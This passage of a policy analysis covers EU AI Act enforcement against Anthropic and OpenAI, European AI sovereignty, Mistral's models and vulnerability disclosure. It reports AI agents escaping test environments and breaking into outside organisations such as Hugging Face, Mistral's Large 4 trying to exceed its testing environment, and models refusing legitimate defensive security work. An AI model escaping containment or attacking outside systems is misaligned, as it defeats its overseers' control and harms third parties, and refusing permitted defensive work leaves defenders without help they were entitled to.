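Counting flaws also requires people to check them. Mythos Preview often overstated the severity of real flaws, so a supervisor that relied on its ratings could order a bank to fix minor problems first. Repairs are slow, too. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated in September that developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found.

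Supervisors have ways around the problem. They can require banks with access to submit the searches they ran as well as the flaws they found. They can ask a public laboratory to do the testing, as the Bank of England could ask AISI, or they can test a freely available model. If an open-weight model breaks into a bank's test network, the network is weak. If the model fails, the network may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

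The AI Act could help the ECB only indirectly, because it gives the Commission powers over model developers but does not give a bank supervisor the right to use a model.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so they include Claude and GPT. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as serious cyberattacks.

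| Article | Power | Use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | From 29 August |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | None announced |
| 101 | Fine the developer | None |

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act already requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the information wanted. The AI Office may talk informally with the company first. Mondaq reports that a request must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

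If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows such an evaluation to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks.

A regulation of 20 July, in force since 10 August, sets out how far this access can go. Under the English text on EUR-Lex, the Commission may demand the source code, the weights and the servers on which the model runs. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) adds that access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Evaluators may inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

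This is much more than the British institute can demand. The logging rule prevents a company from learning which weaknesses the evaluators looked for and preparing for the next test, but it also makes it harder for the company to notice if an evaluator misuses the access or an intruder steals the evaluator's login. Outside experts have to follow security rules, and the Commission must consider any links they had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. Even so, a developer asked to expose its weights without keeping a full record would have a legitimate security concern.

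Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion for breaking its duties, and the same ceiling applies to ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation. (The Act's maximum of 7%, which some news reports mention, is for other kinds of violation.)

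The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. In urgent cases, it can act sooner and order a developer to keep a model off the EU market. Such an order could cut off Europeans' access to a model, as the US directive did in June. But the Commission would have to base the order on a provisional finding that the company had broken a published law and on a risk of serious harm, whereas the US commerce secretary issued the directive in a confidential letter.

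None of these powers gives Europeans access to the model for their own defence. The Commission can test Mythos 5 to check whether Anthropic has managed the model's risks, but it cannot order Anthropic to let a Belgian water company use it. ENISA got its access through negotiation.

### Models that are not on sale in the EU

The EU's AI Act, as amended in July, covers developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time (SpringLex, 2024). A California company that sells a model in Paris is covered. If it offers a model only to Americans, the Commission has no clear power over that model, even if the model is good at attacking European networks.

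The definition applies less clearly to a model offered to a few selected European organisations. It does not require a public release or a minimum number of customers, so supplying Mythos 5 to approved European partners probably counts. The Commission's legal position on Mythos Preview in April was weak because few European organisations, if any, had the model, and the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August.

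The Commission's power over a model therefore depends partly on Europeans being allowed to buy it. If the June ban had lasted, the Commission might have struggled to claim the right to examine later versions that never reached Europe. A developer that dislikes European scrutiny can also withhold a model from Europe. It would lose European sales, which are the Commission's main source of leverage, but the loss might be small for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which goes to only a few approved customers.

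An evaluation could also subject a developer to conflicting requirements from two governments. The US Commerce Department can still require a licence, by letter, to send a model's weights abroad. If it did so while the Commission demanded those weights, the company would risk a fine from the Commission for withholding them or US penalties for sending them without a licence.

### Models that are still in testing

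The summer's incidents raised a different question, whether the Act applied at all, because the agents got into outside organisations during the companies' tests. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* tells companies that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market.

An unnamed Commission official interpreted the rules in a way that would cover the incidents. The official said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal battles.

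The official's argument is understandable but has little support in the Act's text. A model that breaks into a company's servers affects the market, but nobody has made it available to customers there. If every effect on the EU market counted as placing a model on the market, the Act's definition of that term would exclude very little. The interpretation also fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around them, while Claude was connected to the real internet because of a testing partner's configuration error.

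The exclusion for testing has an exception. In the text kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, it reads "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The agents did act on real systems, but the phrase suggests a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company had planned to test its agents on other people's servers.

The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on what the companies already sell in Europe. According to KultureGeek's summary of Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks from both their development and their use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. On this theory, the break-in is evidence that a company did not properly assess a risk, whether or not the agent that escaped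 was itself a product.

Some of the models may not have been experimental. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models in Anthropic's three incidents included Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, as well as Mythos 5 and an internal model. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale in Europe when it broke in, the exclusion for models before release might not protect Anthropic. The company could argue that the exclusion covers testing itself, and that a cyber test is research even if customers can buy the model. That argument is weak because the text excludes testing "prior to" a model's placement on the market.

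Another problem for the Commission is that the incidents it is asking about took place before 2 August, when it gained its enforcement powers. The developers' duties had applied for a year by then, but a company might still argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid part of this argument by examining how the companies changed their risk assessments afterwards, and KultureGeek reports that it has asked about this.

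### From questions to planned investigations

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Some covered safety and security, including outside testing and the monitoring of models in use, and others covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). Mondaq writes that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that figure was probably the total for both groups.

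According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission sent its safety questions to only some advanced developers because it had already been talking closely with others. Not receiving a letter therefore did not necessarily mean that the Commission trusted a company more or less.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Constantin, the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss models escaping their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. He co-wrote the study of technology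 companies as "power brokers" in the AI race.

Accounts differ on the order of events. Bloomberg dates the questions about the break-ins to October, but the subjects Virkkunen listed that month match the August requests. KultureGeek, a small French technology site, reports that each company received two requests, a general one in August and one about the break-ins in October, which would explain the difference. Neither this account nor the site's date of 24 November for the replies is confirmed elsewhere.

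On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

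Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a violation, and the Commission could close the case without imposing a fine. It could have kept asking questions without opening proceedings, so the plan suggests that the replies did not satisfy officials, or that officials want to make the case formal before the companies challenge their authority.

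### The American objection

Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to increase tension with Washington. The complaint has a factual basis. Both companies facing proceedings are American, and a law that is strictest on the most capable models will mostly affect American companies, which build most of them.

The Commission's public comments in December covered procedure and did not answer the accusation. Virkkunen had partly answered it in October, when she told reporters that Chinese companies had also received questions, according to TVN24. She said the purpose was to keep insufficiently tested products off the market while competition is fierce. The Act also applies the same thresholds to European developers.

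The Commission chooses whom to investigate, so it could treat companies unequally even if the rules are the same for all of them. In this case, the choice has an explanation other than nationality, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their agents attacked outside organisations. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but neither company is reported to face proceedings, so being American was evidently not enough to prompt an investigation. How the Commission treats a Chinese or European developer after a similar break-in would be a better test of the accusation.

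Virkkunen suggested in October that the companies' talk of catastrophic danger might be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission had spent months seeking Mythos for ENISA. That is compatible with her position if she means general sale, since ENISA was asking to test a restricted model. European companies' requests for the same model would be harder to reconcile with it.

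### Whether keeping allies out preserves a lead

Denying an allied regulator access to a model protects the American lead over China only if that access would help China catch up. Briefings pose very little danger of this. Documents can reveal more if they describe how a developer trained its model, but a list of failed safety tests would not help a competitor much.

With hosted testing, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but a Chinese agency that broke into ENISA's account could still use the model for attacks or collect its answers for distillation until someone noticed. Large-scale copying would stand out because a small team of testers normally sends far fewer requests than a company trying to copy a model. The known break-in at Mythos Preview came from elsewhere and relied on information from a data breach at Mercor, an outside company. AISI had been testing Anthropic's models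 for months by then, and no leak from it to China is publicly known.

An Article 92 evaluation could be riskier because the theft of a copy of the weights could not be undone. The American concern is reasonable, especially if the Commission also asks the developer to stop logging. But the regulation allows evaluators to work inside the developer's systems, where they could inspect the weights without taking a copy to Brussels. The risk justifies insisting on that arrangement, but not refusing the evaluation altogether.

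ENISA waited 93 days for Mythos 5, which is about 44% of the lead over Chinese open-weight models if that lead was seven months, or 77% if it was four. The wait was five months if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and that could have been the entire lead. The loss to European security was smaller than that, because ENISA does not patch most networks and some European organisations had their own access. Still, the time was valuable only while attackers had nothing comparable, and ENISA's wait did not delay China.

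Withholding the model could give Washington other advantages. When European defenders report a flaw in widely used software, the resulting patch also protects Chinese networks, and the NSA may lose a way in. That would hurt American spying, but so would letting any other defender use the model, including the American companies that Washington allowed to continue, so it is not a reason to single out a European agency. Washington could also trade access for gentler enforcement of the AI Act, but this would give it leverage over Europe without putting China further behind.

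Allied testing adds a safety risk because a model might escape from any new test site. In July, Mythos 5 attacked real people from a British evaluation. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company's own evaluation, so these incidents are a reason to test carefully rather than to test only in America.

The United States also loses information when allies cannot test its models. AISI has published some of the most useful measurements of how far Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American ones, and it worked with its American counterpart to assess Kimi K3. Measuring that gap requires access to both sets of models. Without allied testers, Washington would rely more on its own agencies, and on companies with an interest in the answer, to judge how close China is.

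## Dependence on foreign models and the pursuit of AI sovereignty

Allied governments learned in 2026 that access to the best models depended on decisions in Washington and San Francisco. Many European politicians concluded that their countries needed AI sovereignty, a state's ability to build, run or reliably obtain the AI it needs without another state's permission.

### What a sovereign state would need

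| Part | What it provides | How another state could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power to train and run models | Refuse to sell more |
| Data centres | A place to run the chips under local law | Sabotage them, or give orders to a foreign owner |
| Weights | Use of a model without its developer | Keep newer versions back |
| Skilled people | The ability to train, adapt and repair models | Hire them away |
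| Legal control | The final say on who may use a model | Give orders to a developer under its own law |

Few countries have all five. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, has its own weights, its own staff and data centres in Europe, and is subject to French law. But it trained its newest model on 3,800 chips from Nvidia, an American company. A bank that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it for as long as it likes, but depends on a Chinese company for the next model.

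People disagree about how much independence AI sovereignty requires. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, so a country that buys everything abroad has very little. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy thinks a country must be able to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict but need not be self-sufficient. By his definition, a sufficiently reliable contract with a foreign supplier could be enough.

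### Fears of a country without a frontier developer

A country with no frontier developer fears that a foreign supplier will cut off its access to models, or that attackers will get a strong model before its own defenders do.

European bank supervisors worried mainly about cyberattacks. Clubic's *Bientôt un Claude Mythos "made in France"* reports that Frank Elderson, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, warned banks that defenders without a model like Mythos would be in trouble if attackers got one. *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (Colliander, 2026) reports that on 7 July the ECB's head of supervision, Claudia Buch, asked the chief executives of about 110 banks to submit a plan against AI-driven cyber threats by 31 October.

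Using a foreign model can also expose secrets. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the French National Assembly that the army's source code must not go through Mythos because this would create an irreparable dependence (Cybersec Italia's *Mistral come alternativa europea a Mythos*). Mensch sells an alternative, but his concern is reasonable because a customer with hosted access has to send its code to someone else's servers.

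These fears call for different remedies. Even a mediocre backup model on a country's own servers protects it against a cutoff. To defend against attackers, a country needs a model about as good as theirs, wherever it comes from. Guaranteed access to an American model would meet that need, but the French army would still have to show its code to a foreign company.

### Clancy and Naugle's model

Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the US nuclear weapons complex. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, without data. It builds up from small units to whole countries:

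1. The smallest unit is a cabinet of AI servers, which holds a certain number of chips, uses electricity and water, and supplies computing power.
2. Data centres house many cabinets.
3. Adding up the data centres gives a country's total computing power, which it divides between training new models and running existing ones.
4. Growth creates shortages of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled staff. Shortages prompt investment, but new capacity arrives late, and each resource has its own delay. A country may have plenty of chips and no power to run them.
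5. Foreign models, data centres and workers let a country grow past its domestic limits for a while.
6. If a rival's growth looks threatening, the country can raise its own limits or try to damage the rival's resources. The rival has the same choice.

Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flat as resources run out. They measure national computing power in zettaFLOPS, or billions of trillions of operations a second. By their figures, a cabinet with 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips supplies 0.000128 zettaFLOPS, so a country would need about 7,800 cabinets, or 250,000 chips, to reach one. (They count simpler operations than the American export rule does, so each chip performs more of them.)

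The comparison with air power explains why they care who designs a model. Military analysts sort jet fighters into generations, and a small fleet of a late generation can beat a larger, older one. A country that buys foreign jets depends on the seller, and one that flies from another country's airfields can lose them. By analogy, Clancy and Naugle would judge a country's AI power by its computing power and by how many frontier models it has, both in the newest generation and in earlier ones. They express sovereignty as two ratios:

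sovereign share of computing = domestic computing power / all computing power the country uses

sovereign share of models = domestic frontier models / all frontier models the country uses, for each generation

Suppose a country uses 10 zettaFLOPS, 2 of them its own, so its first ratio, the share that is its own, is 0.2. If it cancels its foreign contracts, the ratio rises to 1, but it loses 80% of its computing power. A government aiming only for a high ratio could therefore make itself weaker. This is a good reason to report power and sovereignty together, as Clancy and Naugle do.

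The comparison with foreign fighter jets does not fit hosted models well. A buyer keeps its jets after a quarrel with the supplier, but it can lose access to a hosted model the same day, much as it could lose the use of a borrowed airfield. Air power also has no equivalent of open weights, since no manufacturer can give every air force a free copy of its latest fighter.

Clancy and Naugle's model contains no real data. A government could use it to identify what to measure and which shortages might hold it back, but France could not use it to decide whether another billion euros would do more good in power stations or in chips. The model is also not evidence that countries will compete over AI, because Clancy and Naugle assume this competition. They describe their measures as notional and plan to build a simulation with real data.

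On 1 March Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. A Gulf state that wants AI on its own soil must therefore also defend the data centres, and it cannot rely on foreign ownership to protect them, since those hit in March belonged to an American company.

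### Reactions to the June cutoff

The European Commission called the US directive "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, added that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. On 7 July the Commission published an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) says the plan acknowledges that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who gets them. Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe, which is used to writing rules, can build fast enough.

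In France, politicians who agree on little else shared the alarm, many of them possible presidential candidates. *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article by Christakis for the IAPP, collects their statements. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the cutoff a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, and Bruno Retailleau warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight. Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, Gabriel Attal declared that the AI wars had begun, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. The quoted statements offer little detail about what to build or how to pay for it.

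British security professionals debated the issue in more practical terms. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Ben Lipczynski of the software support company Origina says that depending on a tool a foreign government can restrict is an operational risk. Others point out that few businesses have tested how they would cope without the small number of models they rely on, and recommend treating these models like any other outside supplier. A company can act on that advice without waiting for Britain to build its own model, by keeping a second one ready.

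Many European companies seemed less worried than their politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes the researcher Francesca Musiani, who says most still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. However, the article's examples can't show how companies responded to the cutoff, because the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica both signed their cloud agreements with Google in May, before it happened.

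Christakis thinks the "kill switch" reading is wrong. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, Americans included. They then used export controls, which distinguish Americans from foreigners, because these were the strongest tool at hand. He finds no equally quick legal route to a domestic shutdown. The president's emergency economic powers require a largely foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping it. Americans also lost access to the models, which would be odd if the aim had been to target Europe.

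He also notes the irony that Europe had long argued that governments should restrict models whose safeguards fail. He criticises the secrecy, the failure to consult allies and the use of nationality as a test, but calls the episode a problem of governance. He argues that Europeans who say they are better off without such models would leave their own hospitals and banks weaker.

Christakis is probably right about the original motive, but his account fits the restoration of access less well, because Washington let American organisations back in first. The case for sovereignty doesn't depend on the motive. A hospital that loses its security tool is equally unprotected whether or not officials in Washington meant to harm it, and Christakis accepts that the dependence is real. The motive matters more for choosing a response. Hostility would call for retaliation or separation, while a clumsy procedure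 might call for a promise of notice and an exemption for allies.

### Mistral's cyber model and Large 4

Mistral began responding to Mythos before the cutoff. On 13 May, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks that had no access to Mythos (PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026)). Mistral had been helping banks search for flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos and now wanted to offer a standard product, so the release of Mythos seems to have expanded an existing project.

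On 26 May Mistral and the French bank BNP Paribas presented their joint work on cyber defence. Banker's *BNP Paribas си партнира с Mistral за защита срещу киберзаплахите* (2026) reports that the bank's chief information officer, Marc Camus, said the debate had focused too much on access to Mythos when other companies also had models. OpenAI, for example, had given its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to several large European companies, including the Spanish bank BBVA (The Paypers' *Mistral AI develops cybersecurity model for European banks*). IT Finanzmagazin's *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München* (2026) reports that when Mistral opened an office in Munich four months later, it promised banks AI without an overseas kill switch but announced no product for them.

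Mistral launched a preview of a general model, Mistral Large 4, in early October. It has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it in roughly two months. The company had also raised €3 billion from investors, nearly twice the €1.7 billion of its 2025 round, which the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML led. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives scores for the preview from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

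| Model | Country | General index | Cyber index | Cost per task, general index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | China | 46 | 56 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | China | 42 | 50 | $0.25 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | France | 38 | 50 | $1.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | United States | 38 | 53 | $0.07 |

This made Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, but at list price it cost almost nine times as much per task as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored higher on both indices.

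Large 4 also beat two much stronger American models, GPT-6 Astra (33) and Claude Opus 5.5 (29), on the cyber index, but only because of one of the three tests the index averages. The American models scored 0% and 1% on that test, where they declined tasks on safety grounds. On the other two tests, Astra averaged 50%, Opus 5.5 about 43% and Large 4 about 34%. Still, defenders can't use the American models' greater capability if the models refuse their requests.

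In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. They then switched to an open model from China's Z.ai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

Mistral released the weights of an improved version of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October. After three more weeks of training, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, rose from 28% to 41%, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 40% and far behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at 60.9%. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called it the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, but a chart in the company's announcement gives it a cybersecurity score of 51%, below MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% (Mistral). According to LeMagIT's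 *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), revised independent tests support the company's claims about cybersecurity but reveal weaknesses in programming. The security company Orange Cyberdefense plans to test the model in depth.

### Four ways to depend less on one supplier

| Option | Cost | Capability gap | Exposure to another state's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | Billions of euros, plus data centres and power | Wide at first, and may never close | Lower, but the best chips are American |
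| Run open weights | Servers and staff | Months | Nobody can recall a copy, but new versions may stop |
| Negotiate access | Investment or trade concessions | None while the agreement lasts | High |
| Pool resources with other states | Shared, plus the cost of agreeing | Depends on what they build or obtain | Spread among the partners |

Building a frontier model is the most ambitious option. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin thinks Europe has to develop and run capable models itself, because the United States can switch off American models at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that Europe lacked the large data centres and the electricity, and that Mistral had fallen far behind. Mistral has since shown with Large 4 that it can compete with Chinese open models on some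 tests, but not that it can match the American leaders.

Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75%. She wants Europe to reach 20% within five years. If world capacity quadrupled in that time, European capacity would have to grow sixteenfold to meet that target. Most of the chips would presumably come from American companies, so success would still depend on continued American sales.

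Running an open-weight model takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Large 4 take up about 1,050 gigabytes and fit on two servers with eight H100 chips each. Serving many users would take more chips, but training the model took 3,800.

The disadvantages are a lag of several months and doubts about the source. Stock warns that China might restrict exports of its models, and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Export restrictions would affect only future versions. Leaks are a serious risk, though running the model on a network without internet access would reduce it. Mistral itself has sold access to GLM-5.3 since August, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, so it evidently considers the risk manageable. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen worries more broadly that companies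 may stop releasing weights, and he wants Europe to have several developers of its own.

Negotiated access is the only option that offers the best models immediately. Röttger suggests contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Dada proposes that Europe invite American companies to build there in return for guaranteed access. But a contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the US government, whose directive in June overrode the company's arrangements with its customers. A useful guarantee would also have to come from Washington, and a later administration might still break it.

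Countries can pool their resources to build AI together or to bargain together. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", after the European aircraft maker, with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Dada wants a coalition of middle powers that each control part of the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes advanced memory and Japan makes chip equipment. Withholding ASML's chipmaking machines would be a strong threat, but the Dutch would lose the sales while every partner shared the benefit. The coalition would need a way to compensate any member that carried out such a threat.

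For most countries, the sensible choice is negotiated access to a foreign model, with an open-weight model as a backup. Suppose an American model finds 80% of the flaws in a hospital's software and an open one finds 50%. If the American model is unavailable for 18 days a year, as in June, it finds about 76% on average. The open model alone would do better only if the American one were unavailable for more than 37.5% of the year. Keeping both costs little more and gives the hospital some protection every day. The backup is worth more than these averages suggest, because a deliberate cutoff would be most likely during a political conflict, when attacks would be too. Mistral makes a similar argument to banks, saying that even a weaker sovereign model is worth having if talks with Anthropic fail.

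### Whether sovereignty adds racers

The obvious objection to sovereignty programmes is that they add competitors to the AI race. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, more competitors usually mean a higher risk of disaster. Kempkey and colleagues add that smaller states at war may deploy AI before they know whether they can control it. They call this argument the most speculative part of their paper, and it depends on such states getting very capable systems, for example through open weights. A sovereignty programme that publishes its models' weights could therefore equip many states besides the one that funded it.

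New developers also have their own attitudes to risk. Stock told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had stopped it. Mensch has dismissed American executives' warnings about threats to humanity as self-serving. Mistral says the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. However, anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

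Supporters of sovereignty reply that dependence on one government is also dangerous, as the June directive showed. With several independent suppliers, one government's mistake would do less damage. Two American suppliers would not be independent, because the same official could restrict both.

How much pressure a newcomer adds to the race depends on how well it does. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if all the teams know one another's strength, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the runner-up. A developer that trails both the Americans and the Chinese, as Large 4 does on the general index, therefore puts no extra pressure on the leader. A European model that caught up would add pressure, so the objection grows stronger the better a sovereignty programme works.

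The objection doesn't apply to every option. A hospital that keeps a downloaded model in reserve doesn't add a competitor to the race, and neither does a country that negotiates access. A joint European developer would add one, and separate national champions would add several. Having more than one European provider, as Hein advises, would make the supply more reliable but would also add competitors.

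## What developers and governments disclose when they believe they are racing

A hospital that keeps a backup model on its own servers still depends on outsiders to warn it if they learn of a flaw in its software, a new model that could exploit that flaw, or an AI agent that has already broken in. Different parties gain from disclosure and from secrecy in each case.

| What could be disclosed | Who gains from disclosure | Who gains from secrecy | What a belief in a race changes |
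|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Users, once they have a patch | Attackers and spy agencies that know the flaw, and users until a patch exists | The flaw looks more useful as a weapon and more urgent to fix |
| A model's capabilities | Defenders, customers, regulators and rivals | A developer that wants to hide its methods or weaknesses | Each result tells rivals how far behind they are |
| Incidents | The organisations affected, and developers that could make the same mistake | The developer responsible and its investors | A government may want to shield its leading companies, or to reassure a rival that an accident was not an attack |

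### Who hears about a flaw first

Coordinated disclosure is the custom among security researchers of telling a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The finder confirms the flaw and reports it privately, the maker writes a patch, and users then learn what to install from an advisory. Most advisories include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The finder may publish after a deadline, usually 90 days, even without a patch, because a maker might ignore a private report.

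Disclosure deadlines work well for a few flaws at a time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Publishing every flaw still open after 90 days would give attackers a long list of targets, but letting the deadlines pass would give maintainers less reason to hurry. Anthropic's policy allows either. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that the policy calls for publishing details after 90 days or a patch, whichever comes first, but elsewhere describes a 45-day wait after a patch. It also allows extensions and lets Anthropic change deadlines in unusual cases. In June, Garrity counted ten flaws still unpublished after more than 90 days.

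Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret, because a flaw that the maker doesn't know about gives them a way into any computer that runs the software. American agencies are supposed to decide whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to say whether it concerns them. A board of officials from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security then weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations against the harm to users, American companies and relations with other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and it requires the board to review undisclosed flaws every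 year.

The process covers only flaws that the government knows about. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find one, the board should review it, but a bank that finds the same flaw with the same model decides for itself whom to tell.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years, until outsiders stole the exploit it had written. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack, which used the exploit, disrupted English hospitals that had not installed the patch.

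An official who believes in a race could argue either for keeping a software flaw secret or for telling the software's maker. A secret way into Chinese networks looks more valuable in a race, but American networks often run the same software, and a rival with a similar model may find the flaw too. In 2017, RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. AI models probably raise that figure. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If rivals are catching up quickly, a flaw does not stay secret for long, so a government that believes it is racing has more reason to tell the maker.

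Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them, often before a patch exists. An American who reports a flaw to a company covered by this rule may therefore also be informing the Chinese government.

### The head-start argument

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Matthew Ferren's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House had the same aim.

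Restricted access achieves this only if people install the fixes before the lead runs out. A report to a maintainer is therefore useful only up to a certain point:

latest useful report = length of the lead − time from report to installed patch

The security company Tuskira estimates the second figure at three to five months for a large organisation, built up from the separate stages, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Most organisations start work only when an advisory appears. They then have to test whether the patch breaks anything else, which commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages. One flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, can appear in 18 or more other packages.

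If the lead is seven months and repair takes five, maintainers need to hear about a flaw within two months. With a four-month lead, the repair would come too late even if the flaw were reported on the first day.

The best public data on fixing flaws come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which tracks those its models find in open-source software. The percentages below are shares of all the possible flaws the models found.

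| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 (6.9%) | 97 (0.4%) |
| Late August | 26,153 | About 2,560 (9.8%) | 202 (0.8%) or 421 (1.6%) |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 (13.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |

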